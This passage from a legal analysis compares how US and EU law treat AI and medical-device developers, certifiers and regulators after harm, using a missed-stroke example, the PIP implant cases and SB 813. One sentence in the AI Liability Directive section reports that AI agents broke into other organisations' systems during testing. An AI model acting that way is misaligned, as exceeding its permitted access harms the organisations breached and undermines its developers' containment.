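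| Presumption in the developer's favour, for example that it took due care | The developer wins unless the victim rebuts the presumption | Texas, for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards |
| Evidence | The court weighs it with everything else | The ordinary rule in American states |
| No effect | The claim succeeds or fails regardless | The British insurer's duty to pay when a listed car crashes while driving itself |

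Under the top two rules, a court can no longer find a developer negligent if it meets the minimum standard, so Kolstad and colleagues' case for a modest standard fails.

### When federal approval bars a lawsuit

Most American injury claims rest on state law, but federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. When Congress set up modern medical device regulation in 1976, it barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. It did not say clearly whether a jury's verdict counts as a requirement.

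Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She blamed the wire that connected it to her heart. The FDA had cleared the wire through its 510(k) process after finding it equivalent to older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue. The FDA had never required the wire to have that design, so a verdict against the design would not contradict any federal requirement. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

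In 1996, a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that he could not sue over the catheter's design or label. The FDA had approved that particular design, and the manufacturer could not make changes affecting safety without permission. A verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have added a state requirement to the federal one.

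The majority in *Riegel* worried that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped. That concern is reasonable for stroke software. A jury that sees a man who has lost the use of his arm may conclude that the alert threshold should have been lower, without considering the patients whose scans would then wait behind false alarms. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' remedies in a law designed to protect them. The ruling also removes liability as a safeguard against the FDA's mistakes.

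A patient can still sue if the developer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. For example, he might have a claim if the developer released a retrained version that failed the tests in its approved update plan. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court barred claims that a company had deceived the FDA, because punishing that deception is the agency's job. The patient therefore could not sue the developer for hiding its program's weakness on the smaller arteries from the FDA.

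### Why most AI devices stay open to suit

Nearly all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, so *Lohr* governs most claims about them. The exceptions are narrow. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court barred a claim over the warning on a box of tampons, which are also 510(k) devices, because the FDA had prescribed what the warning must cover. The law is less settled for De Novo devices. A developer could argue that an FDA special control displaces a claim that would require something different, but the argument would protect it only on the point that control covers.

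Courts sometimes bar the maker of a cleared device from telling the jury about the clearance. In 2016 an appeals court upheld a trial judge who had excluded evidence of 510(k) clearance in a case about surgical mesh. The judge thought that clearance had little bearing on safety and that admitting the evidence would lead to a long, confusing argument about what the FDA had reviewed. Other judges have let juries hear such evidence.

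A patient who can sue the developer may still struggle to win. American courts disagree on whether software on its own is a "product". If a court decides that it isn't, the patient cannot rely on strict liability and has to prove that the developer was careless.

### Drugs and airbags

A more rigorous review does not necessarily give a manufacturer more protection from liability. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the damages she had won from the manufacturer. The company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and federal drug law has no clause like the one that barred Riegel's claim.

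Drug approval is at least as demanding as device approval, so the difference in liability comes from what Congress wrote. Legislators who create an approval system for frontier models would be wise to state expressly how approval affects a developer's liability. The draft SAFE AI Act partly does this by making developers liable for certain unintended actions of their models.

Federal rules can also bar a lawsuit when no regulator has approved the product. In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. The federal rules that applied to the car let manufacturers choose among several kinds of automatic protection and introduce them gradually. The transport department wanted a mix of systems so that it could learn which worked best and the public could get used to them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court ruled by five votes to four that the lawsuit was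 barred because a duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. The statute says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the majority held that this did not save the lawsuit.

A rule that gives carmakers a choice does not always protect them under *Geier*. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the rules had permitted either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in the seat at issue. The Court still allowed a suit over the lap belt, because preserving that choice was not an important federal aim. The regulator's reasons would also matter if it let robotaxis use either cameras alone or cameras with laser sensors. A developer sued for leaving out the laser sensors would have a good defence if the regulator had wanted companies to try both, but probably not if it had only thought the sensors too expensive to require.

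### Meeting a standard is evidence of care

If nothing bars the suit, a developer can normally use its compliance with a standard as evidence, but the court can still find the developer liable. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation was meant to reduce, but a product that complies may still be defective.

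Courts are similarly cautious about treating industry practice as proof of reasonable care. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts will probably keep the power to find AI developers negligent even when they follow standards they wrote themselves.

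A certificate deserves more weight if the certifier examined the thing that went wrong. A certificate showing that the stroke program had been tested on the smaller arteries would help the developer a lot, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only the company's procedures, would help much less.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old law continues to govern earlier products. The directive originally said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law, but the EU corrected it in May.

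The Directive expressly makes software a product, so victims of a defective AI system do not have to prove that its developer was careless. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Contracts cannot limit the developer's liability to the victim.

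A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product keeps learning after sale and how it interacts with other products. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so. Stroke software arguably has that purpose, so a missed clot would count against it, though the court would also consider any information about misses in the instructions.

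The victim normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link. The Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** a victim with a plausible claim can obtain relevant evidence from the developer. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes a defect.
- **Broken safety rules:** the court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
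- **Obvious malfunctions:** the court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
- **Typical harm:** once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.
- **Complex cases:** if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

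The last of these helps most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, not merely probable. The developer can rebut every presumption, but it gets no presumption that a product is safe because it complies with all the rules.

### Two defences that sound broader than they are

A developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This defence covers defects that the law forced the developer to build in. Suppose a regulation required every stroke-detection program to use an alert threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would have caught a patient's clot. The developer could then use the defence, but not if the regulator had merely accepted the developer's own choice of 0.5. Following a harmonised standard should not be enough either, because developers are free to comply with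 the law in another way.

The other defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the developer's control. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look. Ha and colleagues found the misses in smaller arteries with only a small study, so it is hard to call that weakness undiscoverable.

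When the defence succeeds, the victim of an unforeseeable failure bears the loss, which is the case that troubled Matthias. Member states may remove the defence. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Software developers also lose this defence if the defect came from an update they controlled, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

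Under the Directive, a developer also cannot reduce what it owes a victim by blaming somebody else. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only a third of the victims' losses because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. Under the Directive, a developer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the whole loss and would have to try to recover part of it from the driver.

### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had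 still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

If a country has missed the deadline for writing the Directive into national law, a patient there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay. Both routes are slower and less certain than suing under a national law that implements the Directive.

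### The AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not help the 600 women whom the recruitment tool in the earlier example unfairly rejected, because it does not cover losing a chance of a job. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped them. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring against both developers and deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. They could also, in some cases, have presumed that a breach of duty led to the AI's harmful output, if the victim proved a relevant breach.

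The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). The argument resumed a year later, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

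The centre-right is divided. Axel Voss, a German member of the same group as Kokalari, is among those who see gaps in the law, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Kokalari's answer misses what the others are asking for. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, but the fine does not compensate the people the company harmed. The Product Liability Directive would not help a hacked business, because only natural persons can claim under it. A developer could also argue that a model it was still testing had never been placed on the market or put into service. The business would have to sue under national law, usually by proving fault. It may be able to do so if the developer's containment was plainly careless, so "no liability" is too strong, but the developer would hold most of the evidence.

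### A safe harbour for certified developers

Some Americans have proposed the opposite change, in which certification would protect developers from lawsuits. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball proposed that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join the scheme would be protected from tort liability, meaning claims for injuries and other wrongs. This is a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's plan for private regulators.

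In his replies to readers, Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to make AI companies careful. A catastrophe would ruin all but the largest, and he says firms tend to ignore risks of that size. He fears that in smaller cases, courts could badly harm AI development for little gain. His plan covers only digital goods, because he expects ordinary liability to work for cars and robots.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 with a similar bargain. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the draft, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), anyone sued for an injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if the AI product held a certificate at the time, except for intentional misconduct. Supporters argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency could. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

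The committee objected that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required. The defence would also have protected deployers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and uses it anyway. If one of its cars kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue the company or the developer. A deployer would also have had a reason not to investigate, since what it learned might help prove intentional misconduct.

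The earlier example of the $8 million precaution also shows a problem with who would seek certification. Suppose a certificate costs $1 million a year, requires the precaution and gives complete protection from strict liability.

| Developer | Yearly cost if it stays out | Yearly cost if it joins | What it does | Uncompensated harm per year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, always held to account | $18 million | $9 million | Joins, but already took the precaution | $0, then $10 million |
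| Only $100 million in assets | $2 million | $9 million | Stays out and skips the precaution | $18 million both times |
| Solvent, held to account half the time | $10 million | $9 million | Joins and starts taking the precaution | $10 million both times |

Ball's plan makes only the third developer safer. The first was already careful, so the plan just frees it from compensating the people it harms. The company that most needs outside pressure has the least reason to join, because the liability shield protects it from damages it could never have paid. The plan would work better if hospitals and other customers required certificates, but then developers might seek certification even without a shield.

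### Weaker versions of the shield

Ball suggests two ways to soften his proposal. For harms above a certain size, the certificate could create only a presumption that the developer met the standard of care. Alternatively, a developer could become liable retroactively if the harm was bad enough for it to lose its certificate.

Retroactive liability would deal with much of the committee's objection. If a certified developer discovers a fault that would cost $2 million to fix and will otherwise cause $30 million of injuries, a complete shield means it would not have to pay those damages. Under retroactive liability, it would have to pay them if it lost its certificate, so repairing the fault is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than one in 15. But the certifier might be reluctant to revoke a certificate, because that would expose a paying client to ruinous claims and show that the certifier's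 assessment was wrong.

SB 813's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The presumption would have protected only developers, and a victim could have overcome it with contrary evidence. It would have changed less than it seems to, because a victim who alleges negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the developer's care is irrelevant under strict liability. The main effect might have been on jurors, who would have heard that the law presumed the developer had been careful.

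That version stalled in committee in May 2025, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Five months later, Fathom told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection. Under the law that passed in 2026, reproduced by CalMatters, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that AI caused harm, and failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

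This is very close to the ordinary rule on compliance. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a developer met a certifier's standards. Some federal legislators want the law to favor victims more. In October a House Democrat floated a draft law that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

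### The missed stroke under four sets of rules

Suppose again that the stroke program is much weaker on the smaller arteries and the patient's clot was in one of them. The patient argues that the developer should have set a lower threshold and given hospitals a clearer warning. In the American cases, the FDA reviewed the instructions, which gave only the program's overall sensitivity. In the European cases, the new Directive applies, and the developer either disclosed the weakness and met every safety rule, or left out a limitation that the medical device rules required it to disclose.

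| | US, premarket approval | US, 510(k) clearance | EU, rules met | EU, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can he sue the developer over the threshold and the warning? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does approval or compliance count for? | It bars the claim | Evidence, if the judge admits it | One circumstance among many | The breach creates a presumption of defect |
| Who must prove the dispute about the defect? | Nobody, as the case ends first | The patient | The patient, with help if proof is too difficult | The developer must disprove it |
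| Who must prove whether an alert would have saved his arm? | Nobody, as the case ends first | The patient | The patient, unless a presumption helps him | The developer must disprove it, if such defects typically cause this harm |

The patient can sue the hospital in all four cases, because approval of the program does not excuse bad staffing. But under premarket approval, the hospital and the radiologist may be the only parties he can sue. In that case, the strictest federal review would shift the cost towards the people who had the least influence over the program's design. If the device is autonomous, he could have nobody to sue, because a family doctor who followed the instructions would not have been negligent, and the developer would be immune unless it had broken a federal requirement or, like the maker of IDx-DR, had promised to accept liability.

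The European case in which the developer met every rule is the hardest to predict. No law required the threshold it chose, and it knew about the weakness, so neither of the two defences helps the developer. The court would have to decide how much safety a patient may expect from a program when only the hospital was told about its limits. A 2015 ruling may help the patient. In it, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could be defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormal risk of failure, even if nobody had shown that the device itself was faulty. Copies of a program are more alike than pacemakers are, so results from other hospitals could be good evidence about the copy his hospital used.

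If the developer broke the disclosure rule, its defence would probably focus on causation. It could still win by showing that no surgeon was available before morning, or that the hospital would have handled the patient's scan the same way if it had known about the weakness. If the developer could show neither, it would owe him his full loss, even if the hospital's night rota also contributed to the delay.

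## When the certifier or the regulator is liable

If the developer has gone bankrupt, a patient who wins full compensation in court will collect little of it. The patient may then sue the notified body that certified the program or the public authority that allowed it onto the market. European courts have spent more than a decade on similar claims over breast implants.

### The PIP fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its implants with a medical gel from one authorised supplier. For years it filled many of them with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone, and hid the evidence during audits. When the fraud was discovered in March 2010, about 300,000 women or more had PIP implants. PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance covered only harm in France, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

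TÜV Rheinland had reviewed PIP's design file and carried out 13 audits of its quality system, roughly one a year, though none in 2005. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and adds that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. It also told the French courts that it had no warning from injury figures, since until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers'.

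TÜV Rheinland's defence is weakest on the gel. Its auditors checked PIP's order forms, which showed that from 2002 PIP bought too little authorised gel for the implants it was making, and that in 2004 it bought none. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody could see this at a glance, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and might have been using up old stock. That would be a good answer to a small shortfall, but not to a whole year without a purchase.

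### Schmitt, and two countries' answers

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her claim to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply with the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court added that the notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that whether patients can claim damages from it depends on national law.

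| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland liable, €3,000 to each woman |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to Schmitt |
| 2018 | France's highest court | 2015 ruling set aside |
| 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice, in another case | Certifiers can be liable to patients in tort |
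| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court, rehearing the 2015 case | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | France's highest court | Liability in the Paris case upheld |

The German court thought TÜV Rheinland could rely on PIP's documents. Langenbucher attributes the split between the two countries to the EU court's decision to leave liability to national law. This explains only part of the split, because both countries' courts applied the same test from *Schmitt* but disagreed about whether there had been warning signs.

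According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), comparing gel purchases with implants would have led to surprise visits that would have exposed the fraud. The court admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional awards of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in all. It did not admit claims from 6,205 others who could not show that they had the certified model.

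In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court, also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary. The subsidiary's staff took part in the audits, played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certificate. The subsidiary had also grown close to PIP, and even set the fee PIP paid the notified body. Women outside the EU could claim too, because people there also trust the CE marking.

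TÜV Rheinland stressed that the court had set aside part or all of the appeal judgments before it. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that the court had definitively confirmed the company's liability. The newspaper's account is more accurate for the Paris case, because the court rejected the company's arguments and set aside only a limit in the company's favour, which had barred one distributor from claiming for the period before September 2006.

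Compensation has been slow. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, February 2023) reported that a court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, almost 13 years after the fraud came out. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two further rulings from France's highest court, in January and June 2024, that a certifier can be liable for failing to make surprise inspections when the facts called for them.

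Regulators acted before the courts had ruled. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced visits at least every three years. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made them compulsory, but only every five years. For the riskiest devices, it also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate, that the materials a manufacturer buys match the number of devices it makes.

### What a notified body for AI would owe

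The nearest equivalent of PIP's fraud would be a developer that shows the certifier one version of its software and sells another. A certifier could catch this by visiting a customer unannounced and comparing the installed program with the certified one. Stroke software is a medical device, so its notified body already has to make surprise visits to the developer. For systems such as the stadium cameras, the AI Act expressly requires periodic audits but not surprise visits.

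If a court applied *Schmitt* to the AI Act, the certifier's liability would often depend on whether there were warning signs. Suppose the stroke developer's technical file describes 30,000 training scans from 12 hospitals, but the contracts in the same file cover only 9,000. A certifier that read both and didn't ask about the discrepancy would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland. If the developer had forged contracts for all 30,000, the certifier would have a much better defence, unless it had also skipped a test that the law required.

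An injured patient can't use the EU's new Product Liability Directive to claim against the certifier (the "notified body"), because the Directive makes manufacturers liable and a certifier does not manufacture what it certifies. The patient would have to prove fault under national law. In *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, Winau, Kaiser and colleagues argue that German law should allow such claims over AI, as it now does over medical devices. A certifier that wrongly refuses a certificate may owe the developer its lost profits. If it owed victims nothing for wrongly granting one, approving a system would carry less financial risk than refusing it.

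Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. The article does not specify an amount or whose claims the policy must cover. Langenbucher thinks the insurance probably protects the developer that hired the certifier, not third parties. But nothing in the wording excludes victims, so a national authority could reasonably insist on a policy that also pays them. The amount would limit how many victims are paid. A €5 million policy would have paid the provisional €3,000 to about 1,700 of the 13,456 women in the Aix case.

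### Private certifiers in American courts

American claims against certifiers often rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law published in 1965. It covers anyone who takes on a job for one party that he should recognise as necessary to protect someone else. If he does the job carelessly and that person suffers physical harm, he is liable if the victim also proves one of three things:

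- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The certifier had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim.
- The harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the certifier's work.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had examined and listed the design. A federal court applied section 324A and refused to dismiss the claim against Underwriters Laboratories before trial.

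In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let Zayda Hanberry sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligently misrepresenting a pair of shoes. She had slipped on a kitchen floor in the new shoes, which she said she had bought because they carried the magazine's seal. The court did not let her rely on strict liability, because the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes.

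Unlike Hanberry, who had seen the seal, a stroke patient has probably never heard of the certificate for the hospital's software. His best argument may be that the certifier increased his risk. Courts usually ask whether the certifier's work left the victim worse off than if it had done nothing, and a certifier that merely overlooks an existing fault leaves the risk unchanged. But suppose the hospital had planned to test the program on 200 old scans and cancelled the test because of the certificate. The certifier's carelessness would then have removed a check that might have protected him. He would do better to argue that cancelling the test increased his risk than that the hospital relied on the certificate, because Section 324A's rule on reliance mentions only the client and the victim, and the hospital is neither.

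He would also have to prove that a careful examination would have found the weakness, and that the certifier's job included that examination. A firm that certified only the developer's management procedures did not undertake to measure sensitivity. Section 324A covers only physical harm, so a job applicant rejected by a badly audited hiring tool needs another legal basis for a claim.

### Why regulators rarely pay

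The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable. It exempts "discretionary functions", broadly, decisions that involve a policy judgement.

In 1973 a fire broke out in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 near Paris and killed more than 120 people. The airline and the victims' families argued that American officials had negligently certified an aircraft whose lavatory waste bin did not meet fire safety rules. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. The aviation authority had decided to spot-check manufacturers' work because it could not inspect everything. The government was immune from suit over both that decision and the inspectors' choices about what to check.

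Kevan Berkovitz was two months old in 1979 when an oral polio vaccine gave him polio and left him severely paralysed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. It held that the discretionary function exception to federal liability does not cover an official's failure to do something the rules require, because the official has no choice in the matter. Where the rules do leave a choice, the exception applies only if it is the kind of choice that involves policy.

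Suppose a binding rule forbids an agency to clear stroke software until the developer has submitted its results for each artery.

| What the official does | Does the exception protect the government? |
|---|---|
| Reads that the program finds 70% of clots in the smaller arteries, and decides that this is enough | Yes, because she weighed the risk against the benefit |
| Spot-checks one file in ten under the agency's policy, and misses a falsified one | Probably, as in *Varig* |
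| Clears the program although the developer sent no results for the smaller arteries | No, as in *Berkovitz* |

Even in the last case, the patient would have to prove negligence and causation. Perversely, this line makes an agency with few binding rules harder to sue. The proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, sets no binding safety standards, so a regulator under it would have fewer mandatory steps that it could be sued for skipping.

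EU law also gives victims little help against regulators. Peter Paul and two other depositors lost money when a German bank failed. Germany compensated each of them for up to €20,000 because it had been late to set up a deposit guarantee scheme. They claimed the rest, arguing that officials had supervised the bank badly. In *Peter Paul* (2004), the Court of Justice held that the EU's banking directives gave depositors no right to effective supervision, and that Germany could treat supervision as a task performed only in the public interest. The court relied on this ruling in *Schmitt*, even though it accepted there that the notified body's work protects patients.

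Some immunity is justified because a regulator that had to pay damages for every bad approval, but not for the patients harmed while a good product waited, would approve too few products, too slowly. This does not justify immunity for skipping a mandatory step. The legislature has already decided that the step is worth the delay, so the risk of damages should only make officials carry out that decision.

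### Should certifiers be strictly liable?

The case for strict liability, under which even a careful certifier would pay, is strongest when the developer is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. The developer in the earlier example has $100 million in assets and, even after buying the $8 million precaution, a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A certifier that had to cover the $900 million the developer could not pay would add about $9 million a year to its fee. The developer would then face the full $18 million a year that the product costs society: $8 million for the precaution, $9 million in added fees and $1 million in expected damages. It would no longer sell a product that brings in only $12 million, and if it sold a more valuable one, victims would be compensated.

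Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI certifiers for several reasons. Vague laws and unsettled standards make lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. Certifiers who fear being sued may demand precautions that aren't worth their cost. Certifiers also usually see only part of a system, so someone else can often prevent the harm more cheaply.

The last objection is convincing for an auditor hired to check a hiring tool for bias, who should not have to pay damages because the tool leaked applicants' addresses. It is weaker for a notified body with full access to the training data. Unsettled standards are a problem for negligence as well as strict liability, because a court has to decide what a careful examination would have involved, and experts disagree about that. The cost of insurance may be the bigger obstacle to strict liability, since few certifiers could find $900 million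 of cover. Some scholars have proposed capping damages for financial gatekeepers. A similar cap for certifiers would make cover affordable but leave victims with the rest of the loss.

Winau and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to show what happens if certifiers face no penalty at all. Some certifiers examine products properly and others sell "courtesy certificates" to anyone. If 80% of developers comply anyway and half of certifiers are careful, about 90% of certified products comply. But careful certifiers have higher costs, so price competition drives them out and the certificate stops telling buyers anything. Penalties reverse this if

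c < (1 − α) · (h + s) · ϑ

where c is the certifier's fee, α is the share of developers that comply anyway, h is the damages for a false certificate, s is the fine and ϑ is the chance that someone reports it. With a fee of €100,000, 20% of developers breaking the rules and a 10% chance of a report, damages and fines must together exceed €5 million. If the chance is only 1%, they must exceed €50 million.

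The model supports liability for careless certifiers but not strict liability, because a certifier that examines the product properly never pays the penalty. Winau and colleagues conclude that damages work better when users can tell that a product breaks the rules, and fines when they can't. By that reasoning, lawsuits would work better for the stadium's false alarms, while the unfair hiring tool needs an authority that looks for problems and issues fines. They were writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which specified fines for notified bodies only when they gave authorities false information. The final Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for notified bodies that neglect their main duties, so a careless certifier in the example could lose money even if someone reported only one false certificate in 25.

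For now, negligence liability with clearly defined duties seems better than strict liability, provided the compulsory insurance also covers victims. Courts could help victims by requiring the certifier to produce its working papers and by presuming carelessness if it kept none.

### Accountability without damages

An authority can punish a certifier by ending its right to certify, which would cost the certifier far more than most damages awards but would also hurt clients who did nothing wrong. Under the AI Act, if a notified body loses its designation, its properly issued certificates stay valid for nine months only if an authority confirms that the systems are safe and another notified body takes responsibility for them. When few notified bodies exist, none of the others may have time to do this. TÜV Rheinland remained a certifier after the PIP affair, and in 2019 Germany designated it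 under the new Medical Device Regulation.

Regulators have no designation that can be withdrawn, so a public inquiry is often the only way to find out what their officials did. Inquiries can also uncover facts that lawsuits don't. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent future ones, and Congress has barred the board's accident reports from damages cases, which makes witnesses more willing to admit mistakes. Investigators looking into a missed stroke could ask the official why she accepted a single overall sensitivity figure, but they could not make the government compensate the patient.

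Legislators can act on an inquiry's findings, as the US Congress did after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. After the missed stroke, they could require results for each artery before any such program goes on sale. In the United States, that would also reduce the regulator's immunity, which covers officials' judgement, including a decision to ignore the weakness in the smaller arteries before the new law. An official who later cleared a program without those results would be breaking a binding rule, and the next patient could sue.
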